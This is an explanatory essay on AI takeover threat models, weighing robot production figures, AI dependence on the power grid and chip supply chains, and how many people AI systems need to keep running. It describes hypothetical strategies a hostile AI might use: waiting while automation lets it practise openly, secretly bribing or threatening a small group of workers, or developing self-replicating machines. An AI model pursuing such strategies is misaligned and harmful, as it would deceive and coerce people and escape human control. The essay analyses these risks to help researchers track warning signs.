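Cotra also considers a route that wouldn't require hundreds of millions of robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to say the chance of this is very low. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks a completely different technology could take decades to develop. Here they disagree about how fast research can go, which counting robots or testing their hands won't settle.

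### How many robots, and how long they last

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they have made:

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total is about 82 million after 13 years and 164 million after 14, so it passes 100 million in the fourteenth year.

Actual production is already higher. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026) gives Counterpoint's third-quarter count as more than 16,000, which brings the nine-month total to over 38,000. Counterpoint forecasts more than 50,000 for the year.

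Other counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports an estimate of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that claims more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid, since some companies sell models with wheels.

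The table shows how much the starting point and the growth rate matter. The last row uses the forecast reported by TechNode of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year.

| Output in the first year | Growth | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles every year | Year 14 |
| 50,000, in 2026 | Doubles every year | Year 11, or 2036 |
| 60,000, in 2026 | 70% a year | Year 14, or 2039 |

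Cotra speaks of needing millions of robot bodies, and Lee of 100 million or a billion. If the total doubled every year from 50,000, it would pass 10 million in 2033 and 100 million three years later. The date therefore depends more on whether the doubling continues than on how many robots are required.

The total also includes robots that have broken down. If output is steady and each robot lasts a fixed number of years, the number of working robots can't exceed yearly output multiplied by that lifetime.

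| How long each robot lasts | Largest fleet at 50,000 a year | Largest fleet at 82 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 960 | 1.6 million |
| Three months | 12,500 | 20 million |
| One year | 50,000 | 82 million |
| Five years | 250,000 | 410 million |

The right-hand column uses the output reached in year 14 of the first example. If robots lasted only a week, making 82 million a year would keep fewer than 2 million at work. Lifetimes of more than a year make less difference while output is doubling every year, because over half of all the robots ever made come from the latest year. Even if robots never wore out, the fleet would be less than twice that year's output.

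Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the evidence has moved towards Cotra's view. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies shipped just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025 and that Morgan Stanley expected China to sell 28,000 in 2026. The bank has since raised its forecast to 50,000 (Liao, 2026).

But most of these robots don't do the kind of work that AI depends on. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. About 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13%) and warehouses (5%). Lee also wanted to see costs and repairs improve. Li (2026) says in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the industry has yet to show that its robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

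### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step.

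If chips last six years, an AI population running on a million of them would need about 167,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. But a system that ran a tenth of its chips at a time and stored the rest might make them last 50 to 70 years, provided that unused chips didn't deteriorate. Solar panels could power a small group of chips after the grid failed. The argument is therefore stronger against a large AI population than against a few copies that have robots and plenty of spare parts.

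AI Impacts argues that an AI that relied on learning all the necessary skills after people were gone would be staking its whole future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would be much more likely to notice, because a chip factory or a private power grid is hard to hide.

Lee has made a similar argument in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that a hostile AI would struggle to build a robot army even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, because large factories need permits and the people building them would ask what they were for.

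A patient system could take the easier option of waiting. If companies automate mines, power plants and chip factories for profit, as Cotra expects, the AI could practise every skill openly, with its owners' encouragement. It would not need a suspicious factory that could expose it. Waiting would still be risky, since people might build a rival in the meantime.

An AI could also persuade or force people to keep working until it could replace them. AI Impacts accepts this possibility but thinks it would be much harder to win over all the relevant workers than a small, chosen group, because the workers live in many countries and hold very different views. The argument also applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that didn't care about its own future could still kill people, much as some human murderers also kill themselves.

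### Power over people who are still needed

An AI must be fully self-sufficient to survive without people, but not to rule them. Every human dictator has depended on farmers, engineers and soldiers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same distinction, arguing that an AI could take control without robots by enslaving people. Cotra also thinks AI systems could keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks.

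Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. These people would need less training than today's specialists, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee thinks such a society could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he doubts people would put up with it.

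Being needed gives people some bargaining power if they can act together. If all grid workers refused to work, they could shut down any AI that relied on the grid, but they would also cut off their own families' power. An AI could also pay some of them to keep working, or threaten them. Binder argues that governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and warns that full automation would remove that need.

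### Counting the people AI depends on

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and she would like researchers to track that number as it falls. She would worry most once it reached thousands or hundreds. A small group of willing defectors or coerced people could then be enough to keep a hostile AI running, and the AI might be able to bribe or threaten 3,000 people in secret, which it could hardly do with 30 million.

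Automation would have to replace 99.99% of the workers to reduce their number from 30 million to 3,000. At 99%, 300,000 would remain. Lee says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. He also doubts that AI could get by with only thousands of people, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

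Researchers could make a first estimate with the kind of data Binder uses. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. Let *d* be the list of goods and services that AI companies buy in a year to keep their systems running, and let *A* be the table of what each industry buys per dollar of its own output. The total output that those purchases require, *x*, is:

x = d + Ad + A²d + … = (I − A)⁻¹d

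Here *Ad* is what the suppliers buy, *A²d* is what their suppliers buy, and so on. *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's share of *x* by its workers per dollar of output gives the number of people.

Suppose AI companies buy $100 million of electricity. Producing each dollar of electricity requires 20 cents of equipment, and producing each dollar of equipment requires 10 cents of electricity. The economy then has to produce about $102 million of electricity and $20.4 million of equipment. If each million dollars of output takes one worker in electricity and five in equipment, that requires about 204 people, half of them outside the power industry.

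This method would miss some people and count others who aren't essential. Binder's US tables leave out foreign workers, including those in Taiwan's chip factories, so researchers would need international data. They would also have to decide whether to include the farmers who feed the engineers. The tables show how many people do the work now, which may be far more than the minimum needed.

Companies could help find that smaller number by recording how long each power plant, data centre and factory can run before someone has to intervene. The number would depend on how long the AI systems had to keep running. They could run almost normally for a month without any chip-factory workers, but a month without grid repairs could be disastrous. Researchers should therefore estimate how many people AI needs to keep running for a week, a year and a decade.

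Even a careful count of the people AI still needs could give little warning of Cotra's biological route. If AI developed machines that could copy themselves from common materials, that number might drop from millions to none without staying in the thousands for long.
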